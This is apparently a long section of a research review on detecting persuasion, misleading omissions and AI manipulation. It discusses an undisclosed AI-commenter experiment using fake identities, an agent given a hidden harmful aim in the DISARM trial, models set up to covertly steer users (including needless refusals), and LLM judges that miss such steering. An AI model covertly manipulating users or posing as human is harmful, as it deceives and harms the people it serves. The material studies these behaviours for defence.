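The experiment was seriously unethical. The forum's users hadn't consented, and its rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The invented identities included a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The moderators found out only after the experiment had ended and told the forum in April 2025. Users were furious, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

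As a result, outsiders cannot check the data. The draft also compared the AI with ordinary commenters without randomly assigning posts to one or the other, so the difference may partly reflect which posts the AI answered and how quickly. The users' silence is also hard to interpret, because the forum's rules forbid accusing others of arguing in bad faith. The experiment is reasonable evidence that AI comments can pass for human ones among people who argue as a hobby, but its figures for persuasion are much weaker evidence.

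### Warnings during a conversation

A warning could help readers notice manipulation they would otherwise miss. Smith and colleagues, whose interviews about an early version of a warning interface came up in the first section, tested the finished version, DISARM, with 488 people. All of them asked the same AI agent for advice. The agent had a hidden harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

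Of these people, 250 saw an ordinary chat window. The other 238 saw a notice after the agent's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, every reply that used a tactic carried a small tag. Clicking the tag highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic, with an explanation of which hidden aim it might serve. A summary of the whole conversation was also available.

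On a scale from 0 to 100, people without warnings moved 15.3 points towards the belief the agent was promoting. People with warnings moved 3.3 points, which is 78% less. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 8 to 16 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The warnings also made people trust the agent less. Their trust in its good intentions averaged 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and their willingness to act on its advice fell by a smaller amount. Few of them confronted it. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% questioned the agent's motives. They disputed its claims about six times as often as they questioned its motives.

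Before each reply, the agent wrote a plan that named any tactic and hidden aim it was about to use, and DISARM took its flags from that plan. Smith and colleagues did this to test the warnings separately from the accuracy of a detector. They had also tried using a language model that saw only the conversation as a detector, but gave up on it. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, its agreement with two human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49.

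The 78% therefore shows what warnings can achieve when their writer already knows the aim of the manipulation. A company that secretly steers its customers won't disclose its agent's plans. Suppose the warnings come instead from the detector in the first section, which catches 80% of manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If it monitors 10,000 advice conversations, of which 100 are manipulative, it will flag 80 of those and 495 honest ones, so about six out of seven warnings will be wrong.

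The trial doesn't show what wrong warnings would do, because every participant was talking to a manipulative agent. It also tested the opening notice, the tags and the summary only together. If the notice alone produced most of the effect, protecting people might not require a detector, but the same notice might put them off honest advice just as much. A follow-up trial could test this by giving some people an honest agent and placing some of the flags at random.

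Smaller doubts remain. People who have just read that a chatbot is manipulative may be reluctant to admit that it changed their mind, and nobody checked whether the protection lasted beyond one session. Disclosure can also backfire. Smith and colleagues cite research on conflicts of interest in which disclosure made people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

### The cost of general distrust

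The easiest warning to give is a general one, that anything online might be fake, machine-written or manipulative. This lowers people's threshold for judging a message manipulative without making them any better at telling manipulative messages from innocent ones.

In *Industrialized Deception*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) summarise several of their own experiments, including *Interrupting the Chain*, and report that greater suspicion did not make participants more accurate. People who knew more about fake news were warier but hardly any better at spotting it. *Can Humans Tell?*, however, found a moderate correlation of 0.35 between familiarity with fake news and accuracy about who wrote a text.

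Staying alert is also tiring. Loth and colleagues report that participants' detection of fakes fell by 10.2 percentage points under sustained exposure. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy also declined after about 30 items, but tired participants increasingly called everything fake. Someone scrolling a social media feed can pass 30 items in a few minutes.

Much of the harm falls on honest people. In the team experiment, more than a quarter of judgments about human teammates labelled them as AI. Admitting to AI help can also hurt them. Loth and colleagues cite work by Nakano and others (2026) in which readers who learned that an AI had helped with a text generally found its author less trustworthy, competent and warm, although readers who knew more about AI minded less. The pensioner would therefore lose some of his readers' trust if he admitted that a chatbot tidied up his kettle review, while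 Ruth would keep her readers' trust by admitting nothing.

Distrust of one AI adviser also spreads to others. By the end of the DISARM trial, after the researchers had revealed the deception, trust in AI assistants in general had fallen, whether or not participants had seen warnings. That may be good for people who rely too heavily on chatbots, but it is a loss for people who get good advice from an honest one.

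More targeted warnings may do less damage. Loth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Spearing and others, which found that warning people about a source's tactics in advance worked better than correcting its claims afterwards. That requires knowing which source to warn them about. Without that knowledge, people may discount all digital evidence. In a paper Loth and colleagues discuss, the computer scientist Emilio Ferrara argues that this becomes rational when checking evidence takes far more resources than faking it. Shoppers who did so would be safe from Ruth's review, but they would also ignore a post in which the kettle company's staff reported that some of the kettles overheat.

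## Misleading messages that contain no false statement

Fact-checkers have more time than shoppers do, and they look things up. But their method tests statements, and a message can mislead people without making a false one. Suppose the kettle manufacturer prints a leaflet containing these five claims:

- "Nine out of ten owners still use their kettle after a year." (The survey left out everyone who had returned it.)
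- "Complaints have fallen by half." (They fell from four to two, and sales fell by half as well.)
- "More and more experts recommend steel."
- "Last winter, a family in Leeds lost their kitchen to a fire. They owned a plastic kettle." (The fire started in the toaster.)
- "Tests show that it boils a litre in under three minutes." (The manufacturer ran the tests.)

The leaflet uses, in order, selective omission, misleading framing, vagueness, implication and a missing source attribution. A fact-check misses each one for a different reason.

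### How a true claim passes a fact-check

Fact-checkers can examine only a tiny share of what people publish, so they begin by choosing claims that matter and that evidence could settle. They would skip the line about experts because it gives no names or numbers to check. They would also skip the story about the fire. Its false message is that plastic kettles cause fires, but the leaflet doesn't contain that claim, and the two statements it does contain are true.

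Next, they look for evidence. A fact-checker who asks for the owner survey will find that 90% of respondents did say they still used their kettle. She will discover the problem only if she asks who was missing from the survey, and the claim gives her no reason to ask. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) has a similar example, in which a city's spending on "administration" rises by 20%, mostly because the city has reclassified its budget. The missing source attribution also causes trouble at this stage, because if three shopping websites have copied the boiling time from the leaflet without saying so, a search turns up what look like three independent confirmations.

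The fact-checker then has to choose a verdict. Complaints did fall by half, so "false" would be wrong, but "true" seems too generous given the fall in sales. Fact-checkers have other verdicts for such cases. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* mentions "out of context" and "mixture" as well as "false" among the ratings that fact-checkers gave to stories on Facebook. These two verdicts are harder to defend, because the fact-checker has to show that the missing fact would change what a reasonable reader concludes.

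Finally, the platform attaches a label to the post and may show it to fewer people. The label covers only the claim that somebody checked. If the fact-checker confirms the boiling time, readers still don't learn who ran the tests.

### From true facts to a false belief

In November 2022, the Washington Post ran the headline "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". It was true, though the newspaper later changed it. Suppose that a town has these figures:

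| | People | Covid deaths | Deaths per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 90,000 | 18 | 2 |
| Unvaccinated | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |

Vaccinated people account for most of the deaths (18 of 28, or 64%) only because they are 90% of the town. Unvaccinated people die at five times the rate. If the vaccine did nothing and the two groups were otherwise alike, about 90% of the deaths would be among vaccinated people, so the 64% figure is evidence that the vaccine works. A reader who knows only that figure might conclude that the vaccine is useless or even harmful.

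A fact-checker who tests the headline will find it accurate. The mistake is in the reader's inference, and one more number would prevent it.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

The harm such stories do depends on how many people see them and how persuasive each one is. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated both for the first three months of the American COVID-19 vaccine rollout.

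The research began with two survey experiments on a total of 18,725 people, using 130 vaccine-related items. Before and after seeing an item, participants said how willing they were to get vaccinated. Fact-checkers had debunked 40 of the items, and seeing one of those lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average.

Other people rated the headlines for qualities such as surprise, plausibility and political slant. The only quality that consistently predicted the effect was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. VaccineNation reports that once the researchers took this into account, whether a headline was false no longer made a significant difference.

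The researchers then used ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 popular links about the vaccine, and combined each prediction with the link's number of views on Facebook.

| | Flagged by fact-checkers | Unflagged but sceptical of the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Estimated change in vaccination intentions per US user | −0.05 points | −2.28 points |

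The first effect is so small because few users saw the flagged stories, although these stories persuaded more people per view. Facebook had about 233 million American users, so 8.7 million views is about 0.04 views per user. At 1.5 points per view, that gives a rough effect of 0.06 points, close to the published estimate. The most-viewed link was a newspaper story about a doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) gives it 54.9 million views, more than six times the total for all the flagged stories. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably never read past the headline.

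The 46-fold difference is less certain than it looks. The experiments measured intentions rather than behaviour, and multiplying views by effect assumes that someone's tenth sceptical headline influences them as much as the first. Facebook also deliberately showed flagged links to fewer people, so fact-checking may partly explain their small audience. The data covered only links, not photos, videos or plain text. Still, these problems would have to be enormous for the flagged links to have had the larger effect.

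The study also doesn't show that anyone was manipulating Facebook's users. A newspaper that reports a death and an official investigation is doing its job, even if the headline leaves people with a false belief. But the results show how large an audience a true but misleading story can reach, and that reach is useful to someone who wants to spread the false belief.

### Reliable news with a new purpose

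A manipulator doesn't have to write such a story if a respected newspaper has already published one. Goel, Green and colleagues, in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (2025), looked for signs of this on Twitter. They studied the news links that a panel of 1.6 million American users shared between May 2018 and November 2021. Other researchers had matched the panel to voter records.

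First, they looked for mainstream articles that the same people shared alongside articles from "fake news" outlets (outlets that regularly publish false content). They corrected for each article's popularity, since popular articles are often shared together by chance. They called the top 1% of articles "co-shared" and compared them with articles from the same mainstream outlets that fell outside the top 5%.

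Then they used software to reduce sentences to simple narratives of who does what to whom, such as "vaccine cause shingles". They collected narratives that recurred in fake news or appeared in claims that fact-checkers had rated false, and counted how often these turned up in the mainstream articles. Co-shared articles contained an average of 0.94 of these narratives, compared with 0.58 in the others. A modest difference remained after the researchers accounted for the politics of each article's audience.

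In their case studies, people who had spread false stories about voter fraud shared a New York Times article about faulty postal ballots in 2020, eight years after it was published. Others used the conviction of one West Virginia postal worker as proof of widespread fraud. Some headlines invited a false inference even in their original context. "Top health expert says vaccinated people are spreading delta variant" is true, but it can suggest that vaccinated people are the main spreaders. Linguists call this an implicature. If you ask who came to the party and someone says "Amy and Bonnie", you will assume that nobody else came, although the answer is true even if ten others did.

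Goel and colleagues conclude that users strategically repurpose mainstream news. Their evidence fits that explanation, but it would also fit users sharing whatever seems to confirm their sincere beliefs. The software processes one sentence at a time, so it would count a false claim even if the article rejects it in the next sentence. The difference between the two groups is more reliable than either group's average.

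Misleading people without making false statements is older than today's language models. *Junk News & Information Sharing During the 2019 UK General Election* (2020) examined 22 popular stories from junk-news sites and found that nearly all put a slant on reporting by established outlets. An LLM makes it easier to search thousands of true stories for the ones that serve a manipulator's purpose.

### Finding what a message leaves out

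Software can search for omissions by comparing a message with other coverage of the same event. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents OmiGraph, a system that takes a news item, finds articles on similar topics from the preceding few days, and splits them all into short segments. An LLM then compares segments from the item with segments from the other articles and describes what the item seems to have left out, and why. The system combines these descriptions with the output of an ordinary misinformation detector to reach a verdict.

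*Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, LCV, that writes down the missing fact. For every sentence in an item, LCV takes three articles from the previous week and, for each one, prompts an LLM for a short phrase stating something that the article contains and the sentence lacks.

Both teams used the same collections of English and Chinese posts. The table gives their macro-F1 scores. An F1 score combines precision and detection rate into a number from 0 to 1, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for real news and misinformation.

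| System | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, an older language model that reads only the post | 0.711 | 0.785 |
| BERT with OmiGraph | 0.753 | 0.841 |
| OmiGraph with the best detector tested | 0.761 | 0.859 |
| LCV | 0.786 | 0.887 |
| LCV without the other articles | 0.742 | 0.844 |

Other coverage clearly helps, but LCV still gets roughly one in five English items wrong. Its exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the reported English accuracy of 0.808 is mathematically incompatible with its F1 scores.

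Neither score measures how well a system finds omissions. The labels mark only whether an item is real news or misinformation, and misinformation includes plain falsehoods. In one of OmiGraph's showcase examples, a post accuses Chicago of having an official policy of protecting criminals who prey on residents. The system detected that the post omitted the city's lawsuit over federal funding, but the accusation is hardly a true statement that lacks context. The English test items are also only about one and a half sentences long, which leaves little room for the kind of careful selection of facts seen in the kettle leaflet.

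Wang and colleagues also tried having an LLM generate the missing coverage instead of retrieving it. Their best version scored 0.742 on the English items, a gain about three quarters as large as the one from real articles. The LLM may have learned some of the relevant facts in training. But part of the benefit may also come from prompting a model to analyze the post more closely, whether or not it finds a real omission.

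Every article leaves things out, so a detector also has to identify which omissions matter. In a sample of 1,000 items, Wang and colleagues found that misinformation more often left out comparisons and other people's viewpoints, while real news more often simplified complicated issues. Many headlines that don't mislead also leave out a comparison, as the headline about covid deaths does.

Headlines may be a good place to start, because the article underneath often contains the missing context. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) introduces a test set for misleading omissions in news previews, which combine a headline with a picture. The test set covers ten subjects, including elections, crime and the environment, and includes only stories detailed enough to explain what happened and why.

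Comparison can also reveal a slant across many articles. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) describes a tool that compares which subjects news publishers select and how they frame them. It tracked the top 20 articles from only ten publishers, and its makers acknowledge that local outlets and subjects missing from its list may never appear in the analysis. All these tools have a more basic limit. They can retrieve only what somebody has published, so they would miss the manufacturer's payment to Ruth, which no article mentions.

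### Asking readers what they inferred

Researchers can test more directly whether a message misleads people by asking them what they believe after reading it. A researcher could show the kettle leaflet to one group and give a second group the same leaflet with a note that the survey left out returned kettles. Both groups would estimate what share of buyers still use their kettle after a year. If the first group says 90%, the second says 60% and the sales records show 60%, the leaflet misleads people, even if its wording is accurate.

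This tests what readers infer, so it can work on framing and implication as well as omission. It can even catch a hidden source. For example, shoppers who have read Ruth's review could say whether they think she paid for her kettle. The Facebook study is encouraging because people's ratings of what a headline suggested were a better predictor of its effect than whether it was true.

The researcher must already know, or at least suspect, the missing fact to ask the right question. Surveys also cost money, and a campaign can produce thousands of messages. An LLM could stand in for the readers more cheaply, but it may draw inferences that real people wouldn't.

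### Tracing a claim to its first source

Several sources repeating a claim provide stronger evidence if they reached it independently. If three websites copied a boiling time from a manufacturer's leaflet, they provide no more evidence than the leaflet alone. *Different Spirals of Sameness* (2019), a study of 713,000 articles from 194 news sources, warns that copying can make a story seem more widely reported and therefore more credible.

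*Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) presents a system for following such stories. It continually collects articles from news sites, groups passages that tell the same story, records each site's attitude to the subject and estimates which sites pick up stories from which others. It identified a network of right-leaning websites that looked like local newspapers but all belonged to one company, Metric Media. The system can find a story's earliest version only among the sites it collects. If the story began as a private email to an editor, the system can trace it back only to the editor's website.

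Chatbots have made tracing harder by adding a source that many people trust. On October 20, 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026), independent researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group.

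Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked chatbots whether Talarico faced any accusations of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both repeated the story from the video. AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, also repeated it, but the pages it cited didn't mention any such accusations.

A voter who saw the video and then asked a chatbot about it would seem to have two sources, although the chatbot had only repeated the video. The citations made this worse by making it look as if reporters had investigated the accusation. The original claim in this case was false, but the same process can remove the source from a true claim and hide who wanted people to hear it.

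Russian campaigns have borrowed credibility in other ways for years. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they placed articles on independent news sites under a false name in 2016, hired unwitting freelance journalists in 2020 and secretly paid American influencers in 2024. A week after the Talarico video, MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reported that videos were misusing real people's names and photographs against two Democratic Senate candidates.

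It isn't clear that Storm-1516 meant to influence the chatbots, and chatbots don't always fail. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines questions based on false Russian, Chinese and Iranian stories. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test was small. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that it covered 30 questions, six chatbots and four search engines.

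Timing may explain much of the difference. One of the August questions concerned a June attack on a monastery, so journalists had had weeks to publish a correction. The Talarico video was less than a day old. Researchers call a gap in reliable information a "data void", and a chatbot that searches the web during one may find little except the planted story. Telling the user that it found only one unverified source would be more useful than confidently calling the story true or false.

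### The line between framing and opinion

People who care about free speech have good reason to worry about platforms hiding messages that are misleading but not false. Every writer chooses which facts to include, so whoever decides that a fact is "missing" has a great deal of power. The story about the doctor's death was legitimate news. If a vaccine did have a dangerous side effect, early reports might look exactly like that story, and a platform that hid them as misleading could do serious harm. Allen and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes them as calling the balance "an extremely challenging normative question with no straightforward solution".

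The worry is strongest when a platform removes or hides posts, and much weaker when it adds a fact. Before the 2020 election, the most popular story on Facebook was about discarded military ballots, most of them cast for Donald Trump. The story was real, but its headline didn't mention that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump. Adding those numbers wouldn't stop anyone from arguing that postal voting is unsafe.

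A German case shows that people can judge an omission without judging the opinion it supports. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes how the newspaper FAZ reported a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. FAZ wrote that only half of respondents considered ARD's programmes politically balanced and that 22% thought they leaned left, but it didn't mention that 19% thought they were conservative. The German Press Council reprimanded FAZ for the omission, but the newspaper remained free to argue that ARD is too left-wing.

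These cases are easy because the missing fact is a number from the same event or poll, and it plainly changes what readers would conclude. Many others are harder. Two honest editors might disagree about whether a report on a protest needs to mention last year's riot, and retrieving more information won't settle that. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* gives a short and a long definition of missing context, and the long one also covers historical background and how the data was collected. A detector that follows the long definition could flag almost any short news report.

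It therefore makes sense to use omission detectors to suggest missing facts to editors, fact-checkers and readers, but not to remove posts automatically. Jennifer Allen, who led the Facebook study, favours letting users help with moderation, as X does with its Community Notes. Users can be biased too, but a note that adds a number leaves the original post in place, and readers can check the number.

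## Detecting manipulation from the wording of a message

An omission detector has to find other articles to compare a message with. Software that needs only the message would be much cheaper to run on millions of posts, and researchers have been trying to build it since at least 2017.

Suppose the kettle manufacturer sends shoppers this email: "Everyone on your street is switching to steel. Would you really let your children near a plastic kettle? Order before midnight." Each sentence applies a kind of pressure that a program could recognise. One approach is to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on thousands of examples labelled by people. The other is to ask an LLM judge whether the message is manipulative, which requires no labelled examples.

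### Classifiers that look for persuasion techniques

Many of these classifiers use versions of a list that Da San Martino and colleagues published in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019). Earlier writers had counted anything from seven techniques to several dozen. This list has 18, which fall roughly into four groups:

- Wording: loaded language, name-calling, repetition, slogans, exaggeration or minimisation, and deliberate vagueness.
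- Appeals: to fear or prejudice, to authority, to patriotism ("flag-waving") and to popularity ("bandwagon").
- Faulty arguments: oversimplified causes, false choices between two options, straw men, red herrings and whataboutism.
- Attacks and conversation-stoppers: casting doubt on someone, comparing them to Hitler, and clichés that end a discussion.

The list includes only techniques that a person can recognise from the article alone. This makes labelling practical but leaves out selective omission and missing sources.

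Researchers then organised shared tasks, competitions where teams test their software on the same labelled texts. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019) describes one that used all 18 techniques. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) cut the list to 14 by merging similar techniques that rarely occurred. Later tasks expanded it to 23 and then 25, and went beyond English news to other languages, parliamentary debates and social media.

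Identifying which technique a passage uses is still hard for software. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, collected about 7,400 examples of 25 techniques from Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian Telegram posts. They tested a simple classifier on passages known to contain a technique, so it only had to identify which one. Its macro-F1 score, which gives rare techniques as much weight as common ones, was 0.19 for Bulgarian, 0.18 for Polish and 0.04 for Russian. The classifier was meant as a baseline and used only short strings of letters from each passage, without the surrounding text. LLMs also did poorly when given few or no examples, according to earlier work cited in *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (2025). That paper proposes having the model pick a broad category first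 and then a technique within it.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would detect persuasion techniques, which are not the same as manipulation. Half of the sentences that Piskorski and colleagues collected contained at least one technique. *Prta* (2020), which presents a tool that highlights such techniques for readers, points out that propaganda can be true, harmless or even good. For example, a health ministry might use a slogan, which counts as a technique, to promote vaccination. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), which used a longer list that included encouragement and the use of evidence, all but three of 7,657 chatbot replies contained a technique, so a detector that flagged every technique on that list would flag nearly every reply.

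The persuasion techniques used in a text may help show whether a human or an AI wrote it. Researchers at the University of Oslo have found that AI-generated propaganda uses a narrower range of techniques than human propaganda and often appeals to unnamed authorities, with phrases such as "experts believe". However, human advertisers also make such appeals, and the next generation of models could easily stop making them.

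### How far labellers agree

Suppose two people each read 1,000 emails and each call 100 of them manipulative, but only 50 emails are on both lists. They agree on 900 emails, the 50 that both flagged and the 850 that neither did. Two people who each flagged 100 emails at random would agree on about 820. The kappa statistic measures agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible, here (900 − 820) / (1,000 − 820), or 0.44. If a classifier learned to copy the first person perfectly, the second person would still disagree with half of its flags.

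Some techniques need more thought from labellers than others. Loaded words are visible on the page, but recognising a straw man requires remembering what the opponent said, perhaps several speeches earlier, and recognising a red herring requires deciding whether the change of subject was justified. Piskorski and colleagues add that vagueness is difficult because the labeller must notice that a clear claim is missing. They had two native speakers label every document, and a third person corrected the results.

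Tone can also make manipulation hard to detect. *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation* describes a sarcastic post that several people recognised as hinting at a politician's corruption, but that an LLM treated as ordinary political criticism. Labellers may also agree that a message uses a tactic but disagree about whether that is wrong, so Shen and colleagues separate identifying manipulation from judging it morally.

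### A test with known answers

Srivastav and colleagues reduced the labelling problem by producing the manipulation themselves. To make the 4,000-item test set mentioned in the first section, they had two small open-weight models answer questions normally until a question touched on a chosen topic. The model then used one of ten kinds of covert steering. Each label recorded whether the researchers had set the model up to steer.

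Each category had two trigger topics, and the table shows the first. The last two columns give the detection rates over both topics with GPT-4.1 as the judge, one for when the researchers told it which category to look for and the other for when they asked only about manipulation in general.

| Category | Behaviour | First trigger topic | Caught, category named | Caught, no category given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
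| Strategic vagueness | Evasive answers | AI | 77% | 4% |
| Authority bias | Made-up credentials | Law | 97% | 97% |
| Safetyism | Needless refusals | Pizza | 99% | 68% |
| Simulated consensus signalling | Claims that most people agree | Intermittent fasting | 100% | 91% |
| Unsafe coding practices | Insecure code | Python | 94% | 72% |
| Commercial manipulation | Promoting Mercedes | Cars | 68% | 97% |
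| Political manipulation | Promoting far-right views | Immigration | 98% | 99% |
| Selective personalisation bias | Echoing the user's beliefs | Electric cars | 80% | 84% |
| Emotional manipulation | Making vulnerable users feel guilty | Food | 84% | 90% |
| Disinformation and bias | False or slanted claims | China | 88% | 99% |

Some of these categories stretch the idea of manipulation. For example, it is hard to see what a chatbot would gain by refusing to discuss pizza. Still, all ten behaviours occur in publicly available models. The researchers gave three of these models five prompts per category, and each showed every behaviour at least once. When a user who felt fat asked what to do about a family-size pizza they had ordered, Grok 3 described them as "drowning in grease and self-indulgence". The researchers chose prompts that were likely to provoke such replies, so the test doesn't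 show how common they are.

To check the labels, three people judged a tenth of the test set without knowing the intended answers. Their kappa ranged from 0.47 for unsafe code to 0.97 for false consensus, and their majority verdict matched the intended label in at least 87.5% of cases in every category. Two of the three had co-written the paper, which somewhat weakens this check.

### Trained classifiers on new topics

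The team first trained a separate classifier for each category. Each classifier converted a question and its answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents their meaning, and learned which patterns in those numbers accompanied the behaviour. The classifiers were very accurate on the topic they were trained on.

The researchers then tested the classifiers on the second topic, so one trained on needless refusals about pizza had to recognise needless refusals about plants. Performance dropped sharply, with F1 scores below 0.15 in several categories. A few classifiers did moderately well, but mainly because the replies had a distinctive style, such as a stock phrase for refusing.

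The classifiers also flagged innocent answers that sounded like manipulative ones. If someone asks what right-wing extremists think about immigration, an honest answer will contain a lot of extremist vocabulary. A classifier that relies on similar wording can't easily tell a description of a view from an attempt to promote it.

A classifier trained on last year's misleading posts about vaccines might do well when tested on more posts from the same year and then fail on posts about an election. This is a serious weakness for a moderator.

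### Three ways to instruct an LLM judge

LLM judges don't depend on a training topic in the same way, and they can follow an argument. Srivastav and colleagues tested eleven judges both with and without naming the relevant category. They also gave three of the judges the definitions of all ten categories at once. The table shows the average results for those three. The miss rate is the share of manipulative replies that the judge did not flag.

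| Judge | Information given | False-positive rate | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Relevant category | 10% | 12% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | All ten categories | 29% | 9% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | No category | 19% | 20% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | Relevant category | 11% | 18% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | All ten categories | 21% | 18% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | No category | 10% | 27% | 0.75 |
| o3 | Relevant category | 10% | 22% | 0.81 |
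| o3 | All ten categories | 13% | 33% | 0.71 |
| o3 | No category | 3% | 52% | 0.57 |

All three judges got their best F1 scores when the category was named, but naming it requires an auditor to already know what kind of manipulation to look for. The setting with no category is closer to what a platform faces when someone invents a new trick. In that setting, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative replies, including every vague one. Claude Opus 4, another leading model at the time, missed only 2% but flagged 66% of the innocent replies.

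Giving GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 the list of all ten categories made them more likely to label replies manipulative, but not much better at telling manipulative replies from non-manipulative ones. With the list, GPT-4.1 missed fewer manipulative replies, but its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 29%.

Models that reason at length before they answer had no consistent advantage. Srivastav and colleagues read the written reasoning of one such model, Qwen QwQ-32B, and found that the reasoning often led the model to accept a manipulative reply as harmless. The newer GPT-5.4 raised about half as many false alarms as GPT-4.1 when neither was given a category to look for, but it missed more manipulation.

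Some of the false alarms may not be mistakes. The test assumes that each reply contains at most one kind of steering, so a judge that correctly spots a second kind is penalized. Small models can also write insecure code without being told to, which might explain why GPT-4.1 flagged 34% of the supposedly safe code as unsafe. The misses are harder to excuse because the steering in this test was obvious.

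### What a flag is worth when manipulation is rare

Half the replies in the test were manipulative. To see what happens when the share is smaller, Srivastav and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

precision = (detection rate × prevalence) / (detection rate × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

With no category given, GPT-4.1 has a detection rate of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.19. If 1% of messages are manipulative, it correctly flags 0.8% of all messages and wrongly flags 18.8%. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are manipulative, is then 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.188), or about 4%.

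For half of the flags to be correct, false positives must equal true positives. The false-positive rate would then have to be 0.008 / 0.99, or about 0.8%, which is less than a twentieth of GPT-4.1's rate. If only one message in a thousand were manipulative, the rate would have to be about 0.08%.

Suppose a forum receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are manipulative. The judge flags 800 of those and misses the other 200, which moderators never see. It also flags 18,810 innocent messages. At two minutes per message, moderators would need about 650 hours to read one day's flags, or about 80 people working full time. They would dismiss 23 or 24 messages for every one they confirmed, and might well start dismissing flags without much thought.

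The formula also changes which judge looks best. Without a category, o3 has the lowest F1 score of the judges, but its precision at 1% prevalence is roughly 13%, about three times that of GPT-4.1. A forum with few moderators might reasonably prefer o3, even though it would miss half of the manipulation. Giving the judges all ten definitions improves their F1 scores but lowers their precision at 1% prevalence to between 3% and 5%. An F1 score from a balanced test is therefore a poor guide for choosing a judge for a real platform.

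Only a large test can show that a false-positive rate is low enough. GPT-4.1 made no errors when checking 400 replies for false consensus, but only 200 of those replies were innocent, so its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, if 1% of all replies were manipulative, only about 40% of the flagged replies would be.

### Judges as a first filter

A precision of 4% is unacceptable if flagged messages are deleted automatically, because 96% of the deleted messages would not be manipulative. It is much less of a problem if a flag only sends the message to a moderator. A moderator who read 1,000 of the forum's messages at random would find about 10 manipulative ones, while one who read 1,000 flagged messages would find about 41. The judge is a useful first filter because the 20% of messages it flags contain 80% of the manipulative ones.

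The judge is more useful when there is already reason for suspicion. Suppose customers complain about one company's shopping assistant, and 30% of its replies are manipulative. With the same error rates, the judge's precision rises to 64%. An auditor who suspects hidden advertising can also ask the judge about that specifically. In the test, naming commercial manipulation cut GPT-4.1's false-positive rate in that category from 32% to 13%, but GPT-4.1 also missed many more cases. Auditors can also combine weak evidence from many messages by the same sender.

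Human reviewers make mistakes too, but they can look beyond the wording of a message. If a cooking assistant keeps recommending the same brand of kettle, a reviewer can ask the company whether it has a sponsorship deal, while an automated judge that sees only the wording can only flag the possibility for someone else to check.

Srivastav and colleagues are more pessimistic and say that detection alone can't yet support the EU's ban on manipulative AI. That seems right if detection means a program that works unaided on any kind of manipulation. Their results are much more promising for a filter that saves reviewers time, though they didn't test how well people and judges work together.

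### Longer and subtler conversations

The test was easy in several respects. The steering was overt, each conversation had only one question and one answer, and the researchers had defined every category in advance. A real adviser could steer someone gradually over twenty messages that each look harmless. In work on the DISARM warning interface, an LLM judge hardly agreed with human annotators on longer conversations.

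*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) later used a judge on four-turn conversations in which each of 13 models advised a simulated user in 1,000 situations, such as choosing a product or planning a career. GPT-4o played the user and also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies. Two of the strategies, flatly denying facts and doubling down on a false claim, never appeared in the 13,000 conversations. Subtler ones, such as flattery and obfuscation, were much more common.

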